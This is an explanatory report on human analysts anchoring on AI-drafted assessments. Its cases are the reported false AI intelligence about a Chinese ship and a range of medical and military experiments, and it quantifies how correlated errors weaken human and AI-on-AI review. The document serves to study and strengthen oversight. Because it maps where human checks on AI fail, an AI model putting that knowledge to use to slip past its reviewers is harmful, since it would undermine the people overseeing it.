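# Anchoring of human analysts on AI output and the independence of human review

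## Why an analyst who has seen the AI's answer may not be a second opinion

Intelligence agencies and armed forces increasingly let AI draft parts of their assessments, and they rely on human analysts to catch the mistakes before anyone acts on them. The analyst usually starts by reading the draft. Psychologists showed in the 1970s that seeing an answer can pull a person's later judgement towards it, even when the answer deserves no weight. Later research on automated systems found that people let a machine's output replace their own checking. An analyst subject to both effects may approve a wrong draft that they would not have written from the evidence alone.

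### A false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a case in which review failed until almost the last moment. According to an intelligence report that went round the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. CNN's sources say the report was false.

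An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. According to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst missed the mistake and commanders treated the report as accurate.

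Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. According to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials dug deeper into the report only just before the operation. They called it off after finding that the analyst had produced the report with the help of AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo.

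This account relies entirely on four people whom CNN did not name. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon answered its questions. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have since asked inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government departments, to investigate. Their letter refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, and the material they released does not independently establish that the failure happened as reported, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

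The biggest gap is how the error was caught, which CNN's account leaves unclear, as Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Someone went back to the underlying intelligence, but it isn't known who, or why at that moment. The answer matters to anyone designing a review, because if a required check before every boarding caught the mistake, the military has a safeguard that works, though dangerously late, whereas if one officer had a hunch, the military was lucky. The Maritime Executive leans towards luck, since CNN's sources described comparable earlier errors and said that no joint guidelines exist for catching them.

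So review failed, at least until the last step, but it is unclear whether anchoring was the cause. To show that it was, one would have to know what the analyst would have concluded about the cargo without the chatbot, and nobody has reported that the analyst formed any view before asking. Perhaps the analyst simply passed on the chatbot's answer, in which case there was no human judgement for it to distort. The commanders, by contrast, trusted a colleague and the format of what looked like an ordinary analyst's report. Some of them probably did not know that a machine had supplied the central finding, since officials discovered the AI's part in it only when they investigated.

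The officials who stopped the operation had also read the false conclusion, and they still went back to the evidence and saw that it did not support what they had read. Seeing an AI's answer therefore does not make it impossible to reject. But one case does not show how often reviewers catch such errors, and CNN cannot report a close call when nobody catches the error.

### What AI now drafts, and who checks it

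An intelligence assessment is a written judgement about something a government needs to know and cannot observe directly, such as what a ship is carrying or whether a neighbour is preparing to attack. Analysts base it on intercepts, satellite images, reports from human sources, newspapers and shipping records. This evidence is incomplete and some of it may be planted, so analysts usually state how confident they are. The main conclusions, called key judgements, come first, and many busy readers read only those.

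Such judgements are often wrong, so agencies have long asked other people to challenge them. A red-team analyst's job is to look for ways an assessment could be wrong. They might ask whether the evidence fits another explanation, whether two apparently separate sources go back to the same informant, or what an adversary would do to create the same impression. An editor, by contrast, improves the draft, and a supervisor answers for it, though in practice one person may do all three jobs.

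On 9 April 2026 the deputy director of the CIA, Michael Ellis, described a plan to put AI "coworkers" into the platforms the agency's analysts use. In Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis says that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sourcing and argument. It will also sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to investigate. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* adds that humans would remain part of the process.

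The two halves of Ellis's promise are hard to reconcile. Key judgements are the conclusions of an analyst's thinking. An analyst who receives them in draft can still think about them, but starts from conclusions that are not their own. The other tasks on the list raise the same difficulty at different stages. If AI sorts the incoming material, it influences which evidence the analyst sees before anyone starts writing. If AI also compares the draft with the tradecraft standards, the same kind of system does part of both the drafting and the checking.

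Careless analysis predates AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and began as an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing much less of its sources. A human author can at least explain which intercept led to which sentence. A chatbot can also produce an explanation, but that is more generated text for the reviewer to check.

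### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the influence of a first-seen answer on a later judgement, even when that answer is wrong or irrelevant. In the classic demonstration, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 for some and 65 for others. The experimenters asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. According to *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay on the effect, the median estimate was 25 per cent among people who had seen 10 and 45 per cent among those who had seen 65. Participants had no reason to treat the number as information about the United Nations, because they had watched it come from a wheel.

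Tversky and Kahneman proposed that anchoring happens because people start from the value in front of them and tend to stop adjusting too soon. *Judgment under Uncertainty* treats this as one of several mental shortcuts that save effort and usually work, but that lead to systematic and predictable errors. This matters for review because random slips by many reviewers would partly cancel out, while a pull towards the draft affects everyone who reads it in the same direction.

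Unlike a wheel of fortune, an AI's assessment usually contains information. A reviewer who moves towards a well-supported draft may be right to do so, so movement alone does not prove bias. It becomes a problem when the reviewer moves just as readily towards a bad draft, or further than the evidence warrants. Experiments are needed to measure how far people move in practice. The 1974 task also differs from the analyst's, because participants estimated a percentage, whereas the analyst had to judge what kind of cargo the ship carried. A suggested category probably influences people in much the same way as a suggested number, and perhaps more strongly, since it also changes the question. Instead of asking what the cargo is, the analyst asks whether it could belong to a nuclear weapons programme, and a good deal of ordinary industrial equipment could.

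Automation bias is accepting what a machine says, or missing what it fails to flag, despite having the means to know better. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a chatbot names the wrong cargo and the analyst writes it down. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an AI that sorts incoming intercepts might leave one out, and the analyst might never think to look for it. Errors of omission are harder to review because the draft contains no false sentence to find. A red-team analyst can confirm every line of such a draft and still pass a wrong assessment.

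*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) defines the bias for military settings as over-relying on an automated system, or handing it too much of one's thinking, even in the face of contradictory evidence. The ship case may not meet that last condition, which is demanding, because nobody has said that the analyst saw contradictory evidence. Keating nevertheless considers the case apparently a textbook example. That is a reasonable reading of the analyst's conduct, if CNN's sources are right. It fits the commanders less well, because they could hardly have been deferring to a machine if they did not know it had produced the finding.

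Keating also cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza. Personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for it, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. They knew they were approving a machine's output, but the reporting does not establish whether they deferred to it because of psychological bias, haste or orders to approve quickly. Research on ordinary users points to psychological bias. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

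Anchoring and automation bias often have the same result, a reviewer who agrees with a wrong draft, but different causes. Automation bias depends on what people think of machines, while anchoring can occur without any trust in the source, as the wheel-of-fortune experiment shows. A warning that the AI makes mistakes therefore addresses automation bias more directly than anchoring. A reviewer who takes the warning seriously and distrusts the draft may still end up closer to it than the evidence justifies.

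Kahn argues that a "human in the loop", the standard phrase for a person who must approve what a machine does, creates a false sense of security. People who favour more human control tend to quote only Kahn's point that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself remove the risk. Kahn also argues that human intervention can make things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer handles the launch better than even elite pilots do and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A reviewer who overrules good drafts also does harm. A review should distinguish good drafts from bad ones, and a high number of objections is not evidence that it does.

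### Three senses of independence

People who set up reviews often say that the reviewer must be "independent". The word has at least three meanings, and people are often falsely reassured because they secure one kind of independence and assume they have the others.

A reviewer is organisationally independent when neither the author of the assessment nor the official who wants to act on it controls the reviewer's work, pay or promotion. Inspectors general are a familiar example. This independence protects reviewers from pressure, because someone in another office can call a report worthless without worrying about what the boss will think.

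A reviewer has informational independence until exposure, the point at which the reviewer first learns the AI's conclusion, reasoning or choice of evidence. It is easy to forget that the choice of evidence counts. Suppose someone had given a second analyst only the intercepts the chatbot had used, without its conclusion, and asked what the ship was carrying. The analyst would not have known the chatbot's answer but would still have depended on its selection of evidence, so both analyses would have left out any intercept the chatbot had passed over.

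A reviewer is statistically independent of the AI when their mistakes do not tend to fall on the same cases. The review is then an independent check, because the reviewer is no more likely to err when the AI's draft is wrong than when it is right. Independence does not prove skill, since a reviewer who tossed a coin would have it. But without it, even a skilled reviewer can miss the errors that the agency needed the review to catch.

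Organisational independence is the easiest kind to arrange and to demonstrate. An agency can give a red-team office a separate reporting line to the director, and an outside inspector can confirm in a morning that the line exists. Suppose that this office receives the AI's draft on Monday and must return its objections by Wednesday. Its analysts are under no pressure to agree, but they have read the draft's key judgements before forming their own. The draft can still anchor them, because anchoring affects even people with no stake in the outcome. Their independence makes them freer to report a mistake they see, but it doesn't help them notice one.

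Keeping the draft from the red team doesn't guarantee that the team's errors will differ from the AI's, either. During the war with Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, a command-and-control system made by Palantir, though questions about the system's role remain open. A human analyst in a separate office who had never seen Maven's output, but who looked up the building in the same outdated records, would very probably have made the same mistake, despite having organisational and informational independence. This would be a shared error, which human and AI both make because they use the same evidence or assumptions, and it can happen even if the human never sees the AI's output. A red team that puts its own questions to the same chatbot as the drafters runs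 a similar risk. Palantir responded to Minab with an upgrade that should make the system re-review its underlying intelligence before it recommends anything, which may well catch stale records but doesn't provide a second opinion.

The three kinds of independence also differ in how an agency can check for them. It can establish organisational independence from documents. It can secure informational independence by controlling who sees what and when, as in blind parallel analysis, where humans record their own answer before seeing the AI's, although this means doing the analysis twice. It can only estimate statistical independence, using a record of cases in which the right answer eventually became known. In intelligence work, such cases accumulate slowly, and some answers never become known. For example, months after the interception that did not happen, CNN still could not determine what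 the Chinese ship had on board.

A reviewer's accuracy does not measure how much the review adds. A reviewer who adopts every AI draft is exactly as accurate as the AI, which may be very accurate, but catches none of its errors. An agency might reply that it cares only whether the final assessments are good. If the AI is right most of the time, a reviewer who reads its draft first will probably be right more often than one who starts from scratch, and will certainly be quicker. For routine questions, that may be enough reason to show reviewers the draft first.

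## What a second reviewer adds, in numbers

Suppose an agency asks its AI a yes-or-no question, such as whether a ship is carrying nuclear components, and then asks a human analyst the same question. If only one of them is wrong, their answers differ and someone can look again, but if both are wrong, their answers match and the error passes review. How often both are wrong depends on each one's error rate and on how strongly they tend to err on the same questions.

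### How often both are wrong

Let a be the chance that the AI errs and b the chance that the human errs. The chance that both err is

ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The product ab is how often the human and the AI would both err if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors, r, is zero when the errors are independent and positive when the human errs more often on the questions the AI gets wrong. The formula comes from rearranging the standard definition of correlation for two yes-or-no variables, as given in *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017).

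If an AI errs on 10% of questions and a human errs on 20%, the square root is 0.12. With r = 0, both err on 2% of questions. With r = 0.3, the second term adds 3.6 percentage points, so both err on 5.6%. Over 1,000 questions, the AI makes 100 errors, and the human misses 56 of them instead of 20. The human is right 80% of the time in both cases, so the difference would not show up in a record of the human's accuracy.

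| Correlation of errors (r) | Both err, per 1,000 questions | Share of AI errors the human misses | Human error rate when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 32% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 56 | 56% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80% | 13% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 100% | 11% |

The table stops at a correlation of 0.67 because the human and the AI cannot both err more often than the AI errs. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) gives the general limit, which is below 1 whenever the two error rates differ. Here, a correlation of 0.5 means that the human misses four in five of the AI's errors, though it may sound moderate to someone used to a scale that ends at 1.

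A less accurate reviewer can catch more of the AI's errors if their own errors are independent of the AI's. A reviewer who errs on 20% of questions, independently of the AI, misses 20% of its errors. A reviewer who errs on only 10%, but whose errors correlate with the AI's at 0.3, misses 37%. However, the independent reviewer also wrongly rejects 20% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 7% for the more accurate one. Which reviewer an agency should prefer depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

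When errors are rare, even a weak correlation makes shared errors much more common. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, imagine a hospital that checks 1,000 diagnoses. Only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the AI model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, about half as many. The correlation is only about 0.10, but the clinician, who is wrong in 9.5% of all cases, misses 20% of the model's errors. The ratio of observed joint errors to those expected under independence is often easier to interpret than r. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio of this kind for software checks, with 1 meaning independence. In the ship example with r = 0.3, it would be 2.8.

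Measuring any of this takes many cases. The hospital's 1,000 diagnoses contain just 15 shared errors, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.9% and 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues calculate that if the hospital rejected any model whose shared errors exceeded 1.2 times the independent rate, a truly independent pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few intelligence offices will ever have 20,000 comparable questions with known answers, so the arithmetic is more useful to them for choosing between review designs than for certifying a particular reviewer.

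### Exposure and shared error

Exposure and shared error both raise r. An agency can remove the effect of exposure by hiding the draft until the reviewer has recorded an answer, but hiding it doesn't help when a forged document has misled the human and the AI separately.

Even when the evidence is good, human and AI errors can be correlated if some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard. The AI errs on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and a human who never sees the AI's answers errs on 5% and 35%. Their overall error rates are still 10% and 20%, and within each group their errors are unrelated. But 90 of the AI's 100 errors fall on hard questions, where the human often errs too. The human therefore misses about 32 of the AI's errors, instead of the 20 expected if all questions were equally hard, which gives a correlation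 of 0.1.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied this problem in software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. They warn that readers may fail more often when the machine fails because the same X-rays are difficult for both, which can look the same in the results as influence by the machine. An agency whose reviewers do worse on bad drafts therefore cannot conclude that the drafts anchored them until it compares them with reviewers who answered without seeing the drafts. If exposed reviewers' errors correlate with the AI's at 0.3 and unexposed reviewers' at 0.1, hiding the draft would cut missed errors from 56 to 32 per 1,000 questions, but no further.

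Ghanem predicts that reviewers will be wrong on the same cases as a machine more often if they see its verdict before recording their own, but says this hypothesis still needs a direct test. A human's answer can also influence an AI. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI model repeated all of a clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. The researchers made this comparison after the trial and it covers only 58 cases, but the gap is very wide. An analyst who tells a chatbot their own view before asking for its assessment may therefore get the same view back.

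There is better evidence that people and AI still share errors when the people have not seen the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In cases where one person and the AI disagreed, they looked at how a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, judged the same case. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. If anything, this comparison understates the problem, because the first person was right whenever the AI was wrong in these disagreements, which should favour cases that people find easy.

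Humans seem to share fewer errors with machines than with each other. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a design in which a human and an AI judge separately and a second human decides when they disagree. In five of six datasets, human judgements agreed less with the machine's than with other humans', after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. This is encouraging for human review of AI drafts, but only one of the six machines was a language model, and a model trained on human writing may share more of an analyst's assumptions than an image classifier does.

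A second AI is a doubtful substitute for a human reviewer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had leading models from three companies choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. With that accuracy and correlation, one model would miss roughly 60% of another's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. A red-team analyst who checks a draft by putting its question to a rival company's chatbot is therefore getting a less independent second opinion than they might expect.

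### Questions with many possible answers

If the AI and the analyst both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. If the agency instead asks what the ship is carrying, the AI might wrongly say centrifuge parts and the analyst fertiliser. The agency can then see that they disagree and look again. It is more dangerous when both give the same wrong answer, because the agency gets no such warning. If they are both wrong on 5.6% of all questions, and each picks at random among four wrong answers, they give the same wrong answer on only 1.4%.

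Wrong answers are rarely equally tempting, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, the 1.4% becomes 4.9%, almost as bad as with a yes-or-no question. A human and an AI answering an open question would probably give the same wrong answer less often, since exam writers choose wrong options to be attractive. But an adversary who plants false evidence also tries to make a wrong answer attractive.

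Researchers need a measure that distinguishes giving the same wrong answer from merely being wrong on the same question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This avoids counting two models as similar merely because both are accurate, but it treats all wrong answers as equally serious. If a cargo is nuclear centrifuges, for example, labelling it "industrial centrifuges" is a less serious mistake than labelling it "fertiliser".

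Numerical estimates seldom match exactly, so the direction and size of their errors matter. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that different models tend to err in the same direction on the same rough-estimate questions, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 after adjusting for extreme values. If an AI estimates 400 tanks and a reviewer independently estimates 380, the true number could still be 250.

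### How far the reviewer moved

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers need to know what a person thought beforehand. If an AI estimates that a country has 80 missile launchers and an analyst's final estimate is 78, the analyst may have moved up from 40, or may have thought 78 all along. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) gives this reason for using weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves. With I for the initial estimate, A for the advice and F for the final estimate, weight of advice is

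(F − I) / (A − I)

An analyst who first estimates 40 launchers, reads the AI's estimate of 80 and settles on 60 has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the analyst ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

Some results fall outside that range. An analyst who starts at 40 scores −0.25 by reacting against the AI and dropping to 30, or 1.25 by overshooting to 90. If the analyst's first estimate was already 80, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If it was close to 80, a small change can produce a large weight. Moving from 78 to 84, for example, gives a weight of 3.

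Researchers treat these cases differently, so published averages are not always comparable. Many count values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, point out that this can hide the size of the effect. They use a variant that divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction, so the analyst who dropped from 40 to 30 would score 0.17 and appear slightly persuaded. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) leaves rounds out of one of its summaries if the advice and the first estimate are less than five units apart. It also fits a single weight to all rounds, which gives the most influence to rounds where the gap was wide.

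Researchers count changes of mind on yes-or-no questions, because an answer can't move partway toward the AI's. A harmful switch occurs when a person changes a correct first judgement to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's answer. The opposite failure is under-reliance, in which a person keeps a wrong answer after seeing a correct one from the AI.

The rate of harmful switches depends heavily on the denominator, so a rate reported without one is ambiguous. Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 harmful switches among 560 judgements by pathology experts, or 7% of all judgements, alongside 29 switches that corrected an error. Berger and colleagues looked only at cases where the person had been right and the AI was wrong, and found that people switched in 20% of them. Such cases made up 13% of the total, so harmful switches came to about 3% of all judgements. The 20% measures how often a correct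 reviewer switches to a wrong AI answer, while the 3% measures how often this adds an error across all judgements.

### Why good advice still makes a reviewer less independent

A high weight of advice can be correct. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to average them, which means a weight of 0.5. The average's typical error is about 29% smaller than either estimate's. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer should move more than halfway toward the AI's estimate.

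A reviewer who moves toward the AI's estimate takes on part of its error. Suppose a country has 40 launchers, the reviewer's first estimate is 44, and the AI's is 80. Moving halfway to the AI's estimate gives 62. If a reviewer who is as accurate as the AI does this on every question, the errors in the final estimates have a correlation of about 0.71 with the AI's errors, even if the errors in the first estimates were uncorrelated with them. Moving only 30% of the way still produces a correlation of about 0.39.

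So the same habit can make reviewers more accurate on average and worse at exposing the AI's mistakes. An agency that needs a single best number is better off combining the two estimates. If it wants to know whether the AI is wrong, the analyst's first estimate is more useful. A gap between 44 and 80 would make most people go back to the satellite images, while a gap between 62 and 80 could pass for an ordinary difference of opinion.

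### What agreement is worth

A reviewer's agreement supports a draft only if the reviewer would probably have disagreed with a wrong one. In the example where the AI errs on 10% of yes-or-no questions, an independent reviewer agrees with 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. When that reviewer agrees, the chance that the AI is wrong falls from 10% to 2.7%. It falls only to 6.9% if the reviewer's errors correlate with the AI's at 0.3, and stays at 10% if the reviewer approves everything.

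Once an analyst has seen the AI's draft, the agency usually cannot tell which of these reviewers it has. An analyst who reached the same conclusion from the evidence and one who went along with the draft both approve it. Recording each analyst's answer before they see the draft would distinguish them, though both could still have relied on the same bad source. Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals not to aim for maximum agreement, because it may reflect shared failure as easily as shared success.

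Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), to convert n judges with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones. Their main panel of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This figure measures how much information the panel provides, not how often a majority vote would be right. By the same formula, five analysts whose errors correlate at 0.3, perhaps because they all read the same draft, are equivalent to about 2.3 independent analysts.

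## How far reviewers move towards an AI answer they have seen

When people estimate a number, see an algorithm's answer and then estimate again, they typically move about halfway towards it, which is a weight of about 0.5. In examples listed by Rosbach and colleagues, general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.54, and Logg and colleagues measured about 0.45 in 2019. Advice from other people usually gets about 0.3. For a review, whether the weight drops when the AI is wrong matters more than the average.

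### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes. It was very accurate on about half of the images and had substantial error rates on the rest.

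In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44. The experts moved towards the AI's figure whether this improved their estimate or made it worse. They moved less when the AI's figure was poor, so they could partly recognise bad advice, but they did not ignore it.

The AI still made the experts more accurate on average. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. On that question, the experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to a right one only 29 times. The same could happen to an agency that estimates how many launchers a country has but acts only if the number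 passes some threshold.

No group in the experiment repeated the task without the AI, which weakens both the 0.44 and the 7% rate of harmful switches. People give somewhat different numbers when they look at the same image two weeks later, so an expert could cross the threshold by going from 24% to 27% without any influence from the AI. If the second estimate and the AI's figure are both nearer the truth than the first estimate, the statistical model can also count the change as AI influence even if the expert ignored the AI. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest, although an earlier review found similar rates of harmful switches, 6% to 11%, in other areas of medicine.

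### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

A wrong suggestion can do much more damage than this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

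*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in the same brain scans both with and without the AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly: suggestion wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding |
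|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. Very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, whereas very experienced readers of brain scans did not change their ratings. But each group made only 30 readings of the misleading scans, which is too few to conclude that such readers are immune.

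The mammogram figures overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the fall from 80% to 20% reflects help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. Sánchez adds that the radiologists knew no patient depended on their answers, and that real systems make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40. But fewer mistakes may not make readers safer, because someone who sees a bad suggestion every few minutes has more reason to become suspicious than someone who sees one a month.

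These are errors of commission. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking experiment on errors of omission, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. The drop is large, although the experiment was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

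### Doctors using language models

Doctors who diagnose from a written case work more like analysts, since they weigh incomplete evidence and write down their reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and inserted serious errors into three of the six for the other.

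Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The flawed recommendations also reduced the share of cases in which the doctor's leading diagnosis was correct, by an adjusted 18 points. The second group saw errors in only half of its cases. If performance on the other half was unaffected, a flawed recommendation lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and diagnostic accuracy by about 37 points in the cases where it appeared. Reading the recommendations was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

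The trial had no group without AI, so the gap again includes the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment that partly addresses this. Wrong AI recommendations made its 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

It is harder to tell how much of reviewers' agreement with a wrong AI answer comes from having seen it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a way to measure this. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients while an AI listened. The AI generated suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some.

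When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% if it was hidden. The 17-point difference is consistent with automation bias, but it could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Because doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer, most of the matches in the visible group may also be errors the doctors would have made anyway. Some of this overlap may come from the set-up, because the AI's only input was the conversation. A doctor who suspected the wrong disease and asked about it would have given the AI evidence for that disease.

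Overall, the visible suggestions seem to have helped. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. However, the doctors without AI had no reference works either, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied a group with more in common with intelligence staff, 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at each picture of an aircraft and decide from the wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine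 countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. Adjusted to count only trials in which it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates still include people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the advice. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first answers in the real rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues combined, the figure was 20%.

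The practice scores may also help explain the difference. With two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability. The two surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in military decisions and AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

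The cadets changed their answers about as often for a supposed human analyst (6.1%) as for a supposed AI (6.5%). Sánchez cites a similar result from medicine, where the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI. So deference to machines in particular can't explain all of the movement, and removing the AI's name from a draft probably wouldn't make its reviewers much more independent.

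### When people hold back

A good deal of evidence also suggests that people trust machines too little. Medical Economics reports that roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject found algorithm aversion, a tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

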